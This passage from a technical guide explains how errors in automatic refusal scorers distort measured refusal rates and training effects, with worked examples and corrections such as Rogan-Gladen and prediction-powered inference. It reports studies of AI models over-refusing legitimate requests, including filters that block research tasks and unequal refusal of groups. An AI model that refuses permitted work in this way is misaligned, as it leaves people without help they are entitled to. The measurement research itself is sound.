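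Quan and colleagues compared a keyword list with a classifier trained on human judgments of refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase rule with a Llama safety classifier on 50 replies to harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried seven scorers on 2,250 human-labelled replies to XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous and, for contrast, unsafe ones. GuardReasoner-8B performed best.

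| Scorer | Source of the check | Se | Sp | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rule | *Beyond a Single Direction* | 36% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Keyword list | Quan and colleagues | 56% | 96% | 0.53 |
| Llama safety classifier | *Beyond a Single Direction* | 84% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Two judges, where they agreed | *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* | 98% | 76% | 0.74 |
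| Trained refusal classifier | Quan and colleagues | 93% | 88% | 0.80 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 0.90 |

The figures for the two judges are calculated from the published counts without weights. The study chose replies on which errors were likely, so the judges probably do better on ordinary ones. The checks also used different replies, so gaps between rows can also reflect differences in the replies. On XSTest, for example, *There Is More to Refusal* found that phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time, far better than the 36% sensitivity in the table would suggest. The accuracy of phrase matching depends on how a particular model words its refusals.

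Newer scorers often have the opposite fault and count too many replies as refusals. Seven of the two judges' 8 errors were of this kind, as were all 6 errors in *DDOR* and all 5 in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, although the human labellers had also split two to one on those last 5 replies. The largest case comes from *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which used refusal phrases and a small language-model judge to find refusals among replies to questions about cultural values. Three annotators reviewed 500 of the supposed refusals and decided that 136, or 27.2%, contained a real answer, often buried in hedging. The annotators knew that the judge had called every reply a refusal, which would tend to make them agree with it, so the true share may be higher.

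A judge may apply one label well and another badly. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked a judge on 200 cases using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the choice between helping, deflecting and refusing outright, kappa was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other. For whether the model had engaged with the user's reasons, it was 0.59 and 0.51, and the judge reported engagement too often.

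Keyword rules give the same reply the same label every time, and anyone can read them. But training may change how a model uses the words these rules look for. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes this problem in a keyword score for harmful content. A refusal that called a request "harmful and illegal" scored 30 for harm, while a dangerous answer without any of the listed words scored 0. An attack that replaced refusals with dangerous answers could therefore lower the harm score.

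### Replies that drop out before scoring

In some runs, no reply reaches the scorer, so its sensitivity and specificity don't cover them. The provider's software may block a request before the model sees it, or a run may crash or return an empty output. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* left empty outputs out of its validation sample, so its error rates don't apply to them.

Wintermute and colleagues' BioSecBench-Refusal separates these outcomes. A refusal by the provider's filter counts as an API refusal (an API is the connection through which software reaches a model), and a refusal by the model itself counts as a model refusal. Errors in the surrounding software and runs that leave no usable output have their own categories. The distinction matters because the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts at legitimate research tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues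 identify the filter's blocks from fixed error messages, which differ between providers. Of 5,136 runs, 509 left no usable output and so produced no verdict. The refusal rates count these runs as not blocked. If all of them were silent refusals, the average refusal rate would be about 10 points higher.

The choice of denominator can change a result as much as training does. Suppose a filter blocks 200 of the developer's 1,000 requests, and the model refuses 600 of the 800 that get through. The product then refuses 80% of all requests, the model refuses 75% of the requests that reach it, and the model's own refusals make up 60% of all requests. Each figure is correct for some purpose, but the training effect defined for the invented model excludes any outside filter, so the developer should switch the filter off for the test. If that isn't possible, 75% is the closest figure, but it describes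 only the requests that the filter let through, which are probably less blatant.

Definitions can also change during a study. *RefusalBench* counted empty or unusable replies as refusals in its main test but not in a later one, because the original judges were unavailable and their replacements failed more often on some models than others. The paper discloses the change, but a reader who missed it might compare the two sets of refusal rates as if they measured the same thing.

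On other measures, dropping refusals can make a model look better. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights and put refusals, evasions and blocked replies in a separate class. That class contained 12.5% of the replies from Fanar, a Qatari model, and almost none from the others. Of all Fanar's replies, 50.3% agreed with human rights principles, but leaving that class out would raise the figure to 57.4%.

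Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They collected 720 replies from three small models to questions about Americans and North Koreans, some of whom had a mental illness. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, which here would remove 154 replies, all from Llama 3.1. In one of the two data sets, Llama refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The scores of the remaining 566 replies would not show this difference.

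Including the refusals in the scoring didn't help. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven scorers of bias, and the ones able to tell biased replies from unbiased ones mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less badly treated than before. Only one scorer showed a larger gap, and that was an accident, because its list of offensive words included "can", which it matched in "can't". Each scorer rates one reply at a time, so it can't measure the unfairness of refusing one group more often than another. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias of the remaining answers.

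Their filter for finding refusals searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, that had a curly one. Without a fix, the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates in the second data set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The same problem arises if the invented developer wants to know how harmful the model's answers are. Suppose that every 1,000 replies include 400 answers before training, 200 of them harmful, and 200 answers after training, 120 of them harmful. The harmful share of answers rises from 50% to 60%, although the number of harmful answers falls by 40%, because training removed a larger share of the milder answers than of the harmful ones. Readers can see this only if the report includes the refusals.

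### Agreement between scorers

Human labels are expensive, but agreement between two automatic scorers is not a safe substitute, because both can be wrong in the same way. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to estimate whether users leave after a refusal. Two scorers, gpt-5.4-mini and WildGuard, agreed on 89% of the models' first replies.

The 89% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because most replies in such logs aren't refusals. The refusal rate ranged from 2% to 22%, depending on the model and the source of the logs. If each scorer had labelled a random 10% of replies as refusals without reading them, the two would have agreed on 82% of replies. At that 10% rate, 89% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.39.

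The agreement rate sets a lower limit on error. With a yes-or-no label, one scorer must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 11%, and at least one scorer is wrong on 5.5% of replies or more. The agreement rate sets no useful upper limit, because both scorers may be wrong on replies where they agree. It also doesn't show which scorer is right when they disagree. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o-mini, WildGuard classified as non-refusals 82% of the replies that the study's main labels marked as refusals. Kireyev suggests that GPT-4o-mini often declined one thing and offered another, which again raises the problem of how to score partial help.

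The choice of scorer affected some conclusions. With the main labels, a refusal from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, reduced the chance that the user continued by 7.1 percentage points. With WildGuard's labels, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points and not distinguishable from zero. The results for GPT-4 changed much less with the scorer. Kireyev advises against using the labels as a gold standard and reports how much mislabelling would reverse each result.

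Scorers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) avoided human labelling by planting the errors. The study started with 193 verified records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and made 416 faulty copies, each with one mistake, such as a dose ten times too high. It then measured how much more often each of six language-model judges flagged a faulty record than its correct original, a difference known as Youden's J. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together about 0.85. When judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't detect faults that left the answer unchanged. A developer could plant known refusals in the same way, though invented refusals may be easier to recognise than real ones.

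### Rare behaviour

Even an accurate scorer can produce mostly false flags when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the developer checks whether safety training has made the model refuse harmless requests, and the true refusal rate is 1%. The scorer for this test has Se 0.90 and Sp 0.98. In 10,000 replies there are 100 refusals, and the scorer flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 replies, or 198. The scored rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and about 69% of the flags are false.

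Even if the scorer found every refusal, 198 of its 298 flags (66%) would still be false. Raising specificity from 98% to 99.8% would instead reduce the false share to 18%. For rare behaviour, the developer should therefore choose a scorer mainly for its specificity.

Ghafouri makes the same calculation for the clinical judges. If 1% of an agent's records contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, and at 5% the figure would be 63%. The experiment contained more faulty records than correct ones, so this problem would not show up in the judges' results there.

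People can check all 288 flags in the refusal example within a day or so and remove the false ones. The missed refusals are much harder to find, because there are only 10 among the 9,712 unflagged replies. A random sample of 200 unflagged replies would probably contain none, which would be consistent with as many as 145 missed refusals and a sensitivity as low as 38%. The developer can find more of them by labelling extra replies where a miss is likely, such as very short ones or those that a second scorer flagged, and weighting the results as before. But finding a refusal that every scorer mistakes for an ordinary answer still requires reading a large number of ordinary answers.

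## How measurement error distorts an estimated training effect

With estimates of the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, the developer can work out how its mistakes affect the difference between the refusal rates before and after training. Even a scorer that is equally accurate on both versions of the model makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Using the same scorer for both versions makes some kinds of error cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but errors in a yes-or-no label don't cancel.

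### Errors that average out

Suppose people also rate the harmfulness of each reply on a scale from 0 to 100. True harmfulness has a standard deviation of 20 points across replies, and training lowers its average from 45 to 35. Each rating contains classical error, meaning random error that has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the true value, with a standard deviation of 15 points. These errors cancel out on average both before and after training, so the expected difference is still 10 points.

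The error only makes the estimate less precise. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²), or 25 points, so with 200 replies from each version the standard error of the difference rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points. Rating about 310 replies from each version would bring it back to 2.0. Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, gives the general rule that random error in an outcome makes an estimated effect less precise without biasing it. Random error in a predictor does cause bias, which matters when someone uses a test score to predict behaviour in deployment.

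The rule also requires that the treatment doesn't change how the measure works. Gilbert mentions "response shift", in which a treatment leads people to interpret the questions differently. The same problem would arise here if training made replies more polite and raters were more lenient towards polite replies. The ends of the scale also cause trouble, because raters can only overrate a reply whose true harmfulness is 0 and can only underrate one at 100. Yes-or-no labels always have this problem, because their only two values are the ends of the scale.

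### Labels that can only be wrong in one direction

If 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for a non-refusal, a missed refusal is an error of −1 and a non-refusal counted as a refusal is an error of +1. The developer's scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so its average error is −0.10 among refusals and +0.15 among non-refusals.

Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, use survey data on food stamps to warn economists that error in a binary outcome can cause bias. They say the common belief that error in an outcome is harmless holds only for classical error, and misclassification of a binary variable is "necessarily non-classical". *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) made a similar argument to sociologists. Errors in a binary variable are always negatively correlated with the true value, and their mean is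 usually not zero. The resulting bias in an average is often so large that a 95% interval has almost no chance of containing the true average.

The negative correlation between error and true value shrinks the estimated training effect. When training turns a non-refusal into a refusal, the true value rises by 1, but the expected error falls from +0.15 to −0.10, so the expected label rises by only 0.75, which is Youden's J for this scorer.

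### From the scored rate to its change

The scored rate, as before, is the refusals caught plus the non-refusals wrongly counted:

p = φ · Se + (1 − φ)(1 − Sp)

The change in p from before training to after it is easiest to find in two steps. First let φ change while the scorer's accuracy stays as it was, which moves p by J times the change in φ. Then hold φ at its new value and let the accuracy change. A rise in Se increases p in proportion to the share of replies that are refusals, and a rise in Sp reduces p in proportion to the share that are not. Together:

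change in p = J(before) × change in φ + φ(after) × change in Se − (1 − φ(after)) × change in Sp

The first term is the true effect, scaled down. The other two would be present even if training had no effect on refusals.

### When the scorer is equally accurate on both versions

If Se and Sp stay the same, only the first term remains, which is why the invented model's true increase of 20 points appeared as 15. The scorer does the same to every comparison, because it squeezes the whole range of refusal rates from 100 points into 75:

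| True rate (φ) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored rate (p) | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

A model that refused everything would score 90%, and one that refused nothing would score 15%. The scored rate equals the true rate only at 60%, which is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), or 0.15/0.25. It is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when the true rate is above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern for language models that label content that breaks a platform's rules.

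The original model happens to be at the crossing point, where the scorer's two kinds of mistake balance. A developer who compared the scorer's total with a human count on that model would get 60% from both, and might wrongly conclude that the scorer needed no correction. Training moves the model away from that point, so the rate the scorer gives after training is wrong, and so is the estimated difference.

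When accuracy is equal, error in a yes-or-no outcome moves an estimated effect towards zero without changing its sign, as long as J is positive. Jiang and Ding (2019) prove this in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* for trials in which some participants don't take the treatment assigned to them, and they credit the simpler case to work by Bross in 1954. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* reports the expected underestimate in two case studies that classified each patient as having responded to treatment or not.

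The amount of shrinkage is much harder to know. Suppose the developer had only the scored rates of 60% and 75%, and knew that the scorer was equally accurate on both versions but not how accurate. The true effect could then be anything from 15 to 100 points. At 100 points, training would have turned a model that never refuses into one that always does, and the scorer would be labelling 60% of non-refusals and 75% of refusals as refusals. Jiang and Ding get a similarly wide range from a trial of two ways to repair a ruptured aorta. Ignoring measurement error, the estimated difference in 30-day death rates was 13.1 points among patients who would follow their assignment. If the death records had equal but unknown error rates in both groups, the true difference could be as large as 92.8 points, even before allowing for chance.

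Shrinkage also makes effects harder to detect. If J is 0.75, detecting a given true effect takes about 1.8 times as many independent replies, because the required number grows with 1/J². *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* calculated the detectable difference for a 2,512-patient trial that used software to find conversations about goals of care in medical records. With perfect labels, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. The smallest detectable difference was larger, but still under 10 points, when sensitivity and specificity were each 80%. An imperfect scorer can therefore be good enough to detect a large effect.

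Measurement error can shrink the difference between two rates without changing their ratio. A scorer with the 36% sensitivity and 100% specificity of the phrase rule in *Beyond a Single Direction* would turn true refusal rates of 60% and 80% into 21.6% and 28.8%. The difference falls from 20 points to 7.2, but the second rate is still a third higher than the first. The ratio stays the same only when specificity is perfect. With the developer's scorer, it falls from 1.33 to 1.25.

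### When training changes the scorer's accuracy

Equal accuracy is an assumption about both the scorer and the two versions of the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls it judge invariance. The assumption can fail even if the scorer treats every type of reply exactly as it did before training. It failed in this way when training replaced some flat refusals with gentle ones.

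A larger shift in style distorts the estimate more. Suppose the same scorer catches 95% of flat refusals, 75% of gentle ones and 55% of silent ones, in which the model changes the subject without saying that it is declining. After training, 100 replies include 20 flat refusals, 20 gentle ones and 40 silent ones. The scorer catches 19, 15 and 22 of them, or 56 out of 80, so Se has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70. It also still labels 3 of the 20 non-refusals as refusals, so the scored rate is 59%, while the true rate is 80%. Such a fall in Se is plausible, given how often the two scorers in Kireyev's study disagreed about GPT-4o-mini's soft refusals.

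| Per 100 replies | True refusals | Missed | Falsely counted | Scored as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Trained model, Se still 0.90 | 80 | 8 | 3 | 75 |
| Trained model, Se down to 0.70 | 80 | 24 | 3 | 59 |

A 20-point gain now looks like a 1-point loss. In the decomposition, the true effect contributes +15 points and the fall in sensitivity contributes 0.8 × −20, or −16. Counting the errors in the table gives the same answer. False refusals minus missed refusals went from 0 to −21, so the estimate is 21 points too low. This is in line with Meyer and Mittag's result that the bias depends on the balance of false positives and false negatives.

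Collecting more data can make this misleading result statistically significant. With 200 prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error of the scored difference is about 2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −5 to +3. This interval excludes the true effect, but it includes zero, so a careful developer would report no clear change. With 10,000 prompts, the interval runs from about −1.6 to −0.4, and the developer would report a statistically significant fall in refusals.

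Se has to fall by nearly 19 points to hide a 20-point effect completely, but a much smaller change can hide or reverse a small effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives the example of a change that raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%, measured by a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the scorer's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's outputs, the gain appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. The same paper shows that the two accuracy terms together can't exceed the larger of the changes in Se and Sp. A developer who knows that neither has changed by more than 3 points can therefore trust the sign of a scored difference larger than 3 points.

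Changes in specificity can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose training leaves the refusal rate at 60% but makes the model's other replies more guarded. Partial answers rise from 8 to 24 per 100 replies, and full answers fall from 32 to 16. Both before and after training, the scorer labels half of the partial answers and one in sixteen full answers as refusals. It correctly counts 54 refusals per 100 replies both times, but its false count rises from 6 to 13, so the scored rate rises from 60% to 67%. This 7-point rise is false under the developer's definition, which does not count partial answers as refusals, though some people would regard them as an improvement in safety.

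This can happen even when J stays the same. Jiang and Ding point out that if J is equal in both groups but specificity is lower in the treated group by more than the observed difference, the true effect has the opposite sign. This could happen if training made the model add apologies and warnings to everything it wrote. The scorer might then detect every refusal, raising Se from 0.90 to 1.00, but misclassify more answers as refusals, lowering Sp from 0.85 to 0.75 and leaving J at 0.75. If the true refusal rate fell from 60% to 55%, the scored rate would rise from 60% to about 66%.

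The analysis so far concerns φ. If training also changes how the model behaves when it recognises a test, that change adds further error.

### Standardised effects

Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the scores to compare results from tests with different scales. This standardised effect shrinks even when the error is classical. In the harmfulness example, the true effect is 10 points and the true standard deviation is 20, so the standardised effect is 0.50. The noisy ratings have a standard deviation of 25, which reduces it to 0.40. In general, classical error multiplies the standardised effect by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. Here that share is 400/625, or 0.64, and its square root is 0.8.

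Gilbert tested how much this matters by simulating 18,000 data sets. In each, 500 people took a ten-question test, and the true effect of a treatment was 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. The usual analysis, which scores each person and then compares the groups, underestimated every nonzero effect. The bias was larger for larger effects and for questions more weakly related to the trait. With the weaker questions, the test's reliability is about 0.66, so an effect of 0.4 should come out at about 0.32. Dividing the estimate by the square root of the reliability removed the bias, and so did models that estimate the trait and the effect together. Giving the better questions more weight made almost no difference by comparison.

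Gilbert then tried eight methods on 10 data sets, picked at random from a collection of 75, all from randomised trials. Their reliability ranged from 0.43, for a survey of parenting beliefs in China, to 0.95, for a mathematics test in India. By the square-root rule, a true effect of 0.40 would appear as 0.26 in the parenting survey and 0.39 in the mathematics test. The methods agreed closely where reliability was high. At moderate reliability, the uncorrected estimates were generally lower than the others, as in the simulation. For the parenting survey, even the sign of the estimate depended on how the method weighted the questions, so a correction can't make up for a very unreliable test.

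The number of answers per prompt can have the same effect on a refusal test. In the invented case, the probability of refusal has a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts before training, so an increase of 20 points is a standardised effect of 0.50. If the developer collects one answer per prompt, the observed standard deviation is 49 points and the standardised effect is 0.41. With ten answers per prompt, the standardised effect is 0.49. Someone comparing the two results might think the second training run had worked better, although the model and its training were identical. Reporting the effect in percentage points avoids this problem.

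### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run usually produces several checkpoints, and the developer often releases the one with the highest score. Suppose five checkpoints all truly refuse 80% of harmful requests, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 independent requests. Even with a perfect scorer, each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points. Typical results would be about 75%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 85%. The highest of the five averages 84.7%, which is 1.16 standard errors above the true rate. A developer who picks that checkpoint and compares it with the original model's 60% will, on average, report an effect of nearly 25 points, of which almost 5 are due to chance.

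Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The textbook chapter *Design*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats it as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variance in its scores is noise, and choosing the top scorer partly means choosing favourable noise. The inflation in the top score grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard errors for ten equally good checkpoints to about 2.5 for a hundred. It is smaller if one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest.

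Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts also helps, because an easy set of prompts then raises all the scores together and doesn't affect the choice. If the errors of the five checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the inflation halves to 2.3 points. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the inflation by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again, a method that allows for such correlations. They show that among equally good models the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

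Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which they compared 173 models. The top two models had tied at 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 points too high. The best score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this estimated error. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

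The distortion can be much larger when developers choose checkpoints on very small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on 36 questions. The peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points when the team retested on 500 samples, and the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. One version was still the best of its family after the retest, but its accuracy was 30.8% in one evaluation on 500 samples and about 23% in a later one, and the team hadn't settled which to trust.

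The same thing happens when developers try many system prompts or settings and report the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the winning configuration's score from the score that the whole procedure of searching and choosing should achieve on new data. In their experiments with eleven open models, reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default. They use some test items to choose a configuration and others to measure performance. If a developer has already chosen a checkpoint, it is enough to retest it on new prompts and report only the second result.

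Fresh prompts don't correct for the scorer's mistakes if those mistakes influenced which checkpoint was chosen. Suppose the five checkpoints all refuse 80% of requests but word their refusals differently, so the scorer's sensitivity to them has a standard deviation of 5 points across checkpoints. Their scored refusal rates will then have a standard deviation of 4 points, even with unlimited data. The highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to be the one whose refusals the scorer detects most often. It will score just as well on new prompts, because the scorer will detect its refusals there just as often.

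Developers can make the opposite mistake by choosing prompts on which the original model did badly. Suppose the original model answers 1,000 harmful requests once each, and the developer keeps the 400 with which it complied to test whether training fixes the problem. The original model's refusal rate on this test appears to be 0%. But it usually refuses some of those requests, and with the between-prompt and within-prompt variances assumed earlier, it would refuse 20% of the 400 on a second try. Training that did nothing would therefore appear to raise the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. Collecting new answers from both the original model and the trained one removes this error.

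### The direction of each bias

*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* warns that equal errors in the compared groups don't always bias an effect towards zero, although many people believe they do. The direction of the bias depends on which variable contains the errors, whether that variable has two categories or more than two, whether errors in different variables are related, and how the researcher analyses the data. The equal-accuracy row in the table applies to a difference in rates when the label has two values and J is between 0 and 1.

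| Source of error | Bias in the estimated effect | In the worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classical error in a continuous score, raw difference | None, but a wider interval | 10 points stays 10 |
| Classical error in a continuous score, standardised difference | Towards zero, by the square root of reliability | 0.50 becomes 0.40 |
| Yes-or-no label, same Se and Sp before and after | Towards zero, by a factor of J | +20 points becomes +15 |
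| Yes-or-no label, Se or Sp changes with training | Either direction, and the sign can reverse | +20 points becomes −1 |
| Best of several checkpoints, scored on the data used to choose it | Upwards | +20 points becomes almost +25 |

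## Corrections when the scorer errs equally before and after training

If the scorer is equally accurate on the original and the trained model, and the developer knows its sensitivity and specificity, the developer can use simple algebra to recover the true 20-point difference from the 15-point difference in scored rates. In practice, the developer has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the algebra enlarges any errors in its inputs. Another correction estimates the difference from the human labels and uses the scorer only to make that estimate more precise.

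### Solving for the true rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which deals with estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their estimator solves the equation for the scored rate, p = (1 − Sp) + J · φ, for the true rate:

φ = (p + Sp − 1)/J

The developer's scorer has Se 0.90, Sp 0.85 and J 0.75. Before training, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.75, or 60%. After training, it is (0.75 − 0.15)/0.75, or 80%. The corrected effect is the scored difference divided by J.

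The formula is undefined when J is 0, and it can produce impossible rates. This scorer would label 15% of replies as refusals even if the model never refused, so an observed rate of 12% produces a corrected rate of −4%. The cause could be chance or a wrong estimate of specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result can also mean that the validation data don't apply to the group under study. Users of the formula usually replace a negative rate with 0. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested a Bayesian version that allows only rates between 0 and 1 in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, and its errors were similar to the formula's or slightly smaller.

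### The cost in precision

The corrected rate depends on three estimates. If p̂ is one point too high, the corrected rate is 1/J points too high. If the estimate of Se is one point too high, the corrected rate is about φ/J points too low, because a more sensitive scorer would need fewer refusals to produce the same count. If the estimate of Sp is one point too high, the corrected rate is about (1 − φ)/J points too high. When the three errors are independent, their contributions to the variance add up:

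Var(φ̂) ≈ [Var(p̂) + φ² · Var(Ŝe) + (1 − φ)² · Var(Ŝp)]/J²

Suppose the original model answers 200 prompts once each, and the developer has estimated Se from 100 real refusals and Sp from 100 real non-refusals. The variance of p̂ is 0.6 × 0.4/200, or 0.00120. The Se term is 0.36 × 0.0009, or 0.00032, and the Sp term is 0.16 × 0.001275, or 0.00020. The three terms sum to 0.00173. Dividing by J², or 0.75², gives 0.00307, so the standard error is 5.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the raw rate. Division by J accounts for a little over half of the increase, and uncertainty in Se and Sp accounts for the rest. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would still be 3.1 points unless people labelled more replies.

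Rare behaviour makes the problem worse. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a health survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of its variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which a separate study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. Similarly, a developer who tests for rare refusals of harmless requests needs many labelled non-refusals to estimate the scorer's specificity precisely.

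Uncertainty in Se and Sp matters less for the training effect than for the separate rates. An error in either one shifts both corrected rates in the same direction, so most of it cancels in the subtraction. With 200 different prompts for each version, the corrected effect of 20 points has a standard error of 6.3 points, which would fall only to 6.2 if the developer knew Se and Sp exactly. Treating the corrected rates as independent would overstate the standard error at 7.7 points.

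The raw effect of 15 points has a standard error of 4.6, so the raw and corrected effects are both about 3.2 standard errors from zero. Correcting the effect makes it the right size on average, but doesn't strengthen the evidence that training changed the refusal rate. A developer who only wants to know whether refusals rose can test the raw difference, provided the scorer is equally accurate on both versions.

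### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased but noisy one. A common measure of total error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* credits Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, with showing that the corrected rate can have a larger total error than the uncorrected rate.

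Correcting the original model's rate raises its error from 3.5 points to 5.5, because the raw rate has no bias to remove. The trained model's raw rate is 5 points too low and has a standard error of 3.1 points, for a total error of 5.9 points. Correcting it reduces the total error to 5.3 points.

Because J is 0.75, the raw difference understates the true training effect by a quarter. With 200 prompts for each version, the raw difference still has a smaller total error than the corrected one when the true effect is below about 17 points. With 2,000 prompts for each, that threshold falls to about 6 points, because extra prompts reduce the variance but not the bias.

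Even when its total error is small, the raw figure is biased towards zero, and averaging over many studies doesn't remove that bias. With 2,000 prompts for each version, its interval runs from about 12 to 18 points, which excludes the true effect of 20. It is therefore safest to report the raw and corrected effects together.

### Intervals and the allocation of labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty from the validation sample. It uses the variance formula above, but the developer first adds about two imaginary refusals and two imaginary non-refusals to the scored labels, and one correct and one incorrect label to each of the counts behind Se and Sp. Without this step, a scorer that happened to make no mistakes on 20 replies would appear perfect. For the original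 model, with the sample sizes above, the interval runs from 49% to 71%, compared with 53% to 67% if the scorer's errors were ignored.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a scorer of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, these 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the rate at which the scorer's false positives and false negatives cancel out. Flor and colleagues had already tested the same kind of interval, developed by Lang and Reiczigel for medical tests, on about a million simulated data sets. Both it and the Bayesian interval performed well, while intervals from several older methods contained the true rate too rarely.

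Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between real refusals and real non-refusals. For accurate scorers, the best ratio of non-refusals to refusals is approximately

(1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

For the trained model this ratio is 0.41, so 200 labels should cover about 142 refusals and 58 non-refusals. When most replies are refusals, an error in Se affects the estimate more than an error in Sp. The uneven split lowers the standard error only slightly here, from 5.3 points to 5.0. The developer also doesn't know which replies are refusals until people have read them, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten refusals and ten non-refusals. The formula is for a single rate. For a training effect, only the error in J matters, and an almost even split is best.

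### Starting from the labelled replies

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead starts with the refusal rate in the human labels and uses the scorer to correct for chance in which replies people read. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen replies from the trained model, and the scorer labels those 200 and another 2,000.

1. People find refusals in 156 of the 200 replies, or 78%. This is already an unbiased estimate of φ.
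2. The scorer labels 144 of the same 200 replies as refusals, or 72%.
3. It labels 75% of the other 2,000 as refusals. The 200 therefore seem to contain slightly fewer refusals than usual.
4. PPI adds the 3-point difference to the human figure, which gives 81%.

The scorer's mistakes don't bias the result, because they affect its average on the 200 replies and its average on the 2,000 equally. But a bad scorer can make the result noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the difference between the scorer's averages by a weight, λ:

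φ̂ = human average + λ · (scorer's average on the other replies − scorer's average on the labelled replies)

PPI++ gives the average of the human labels when λ is 0 and ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The developer chooses the λ that minimises the estimated variance. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that this value is closely related to the correlation between the scorer's labels and the true ones. With enough labels to estimate λ well, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone.

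*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the best weight, λ, for yes-or-no labels. To get λ, the share of real refusals among replies the scorer marks as refusals, minus their share among the rest, is multiplied by n/(n + m), where m is the number of labelled replies and n the number of others. In the example, 138 of the 144 replies marked as refusals are real refusals, as are 18 of the other 56. The shares differ by 0.64, and multiplying by 2,000/2,200 gives a λ of 0.58. The estimate is therefore 78% + 0.58 × 3 points, or 79.7%. It moves less from 78% than it would under ordinary PPI because the scorer's mark is only partial evidence of whether a reply is a refusal.

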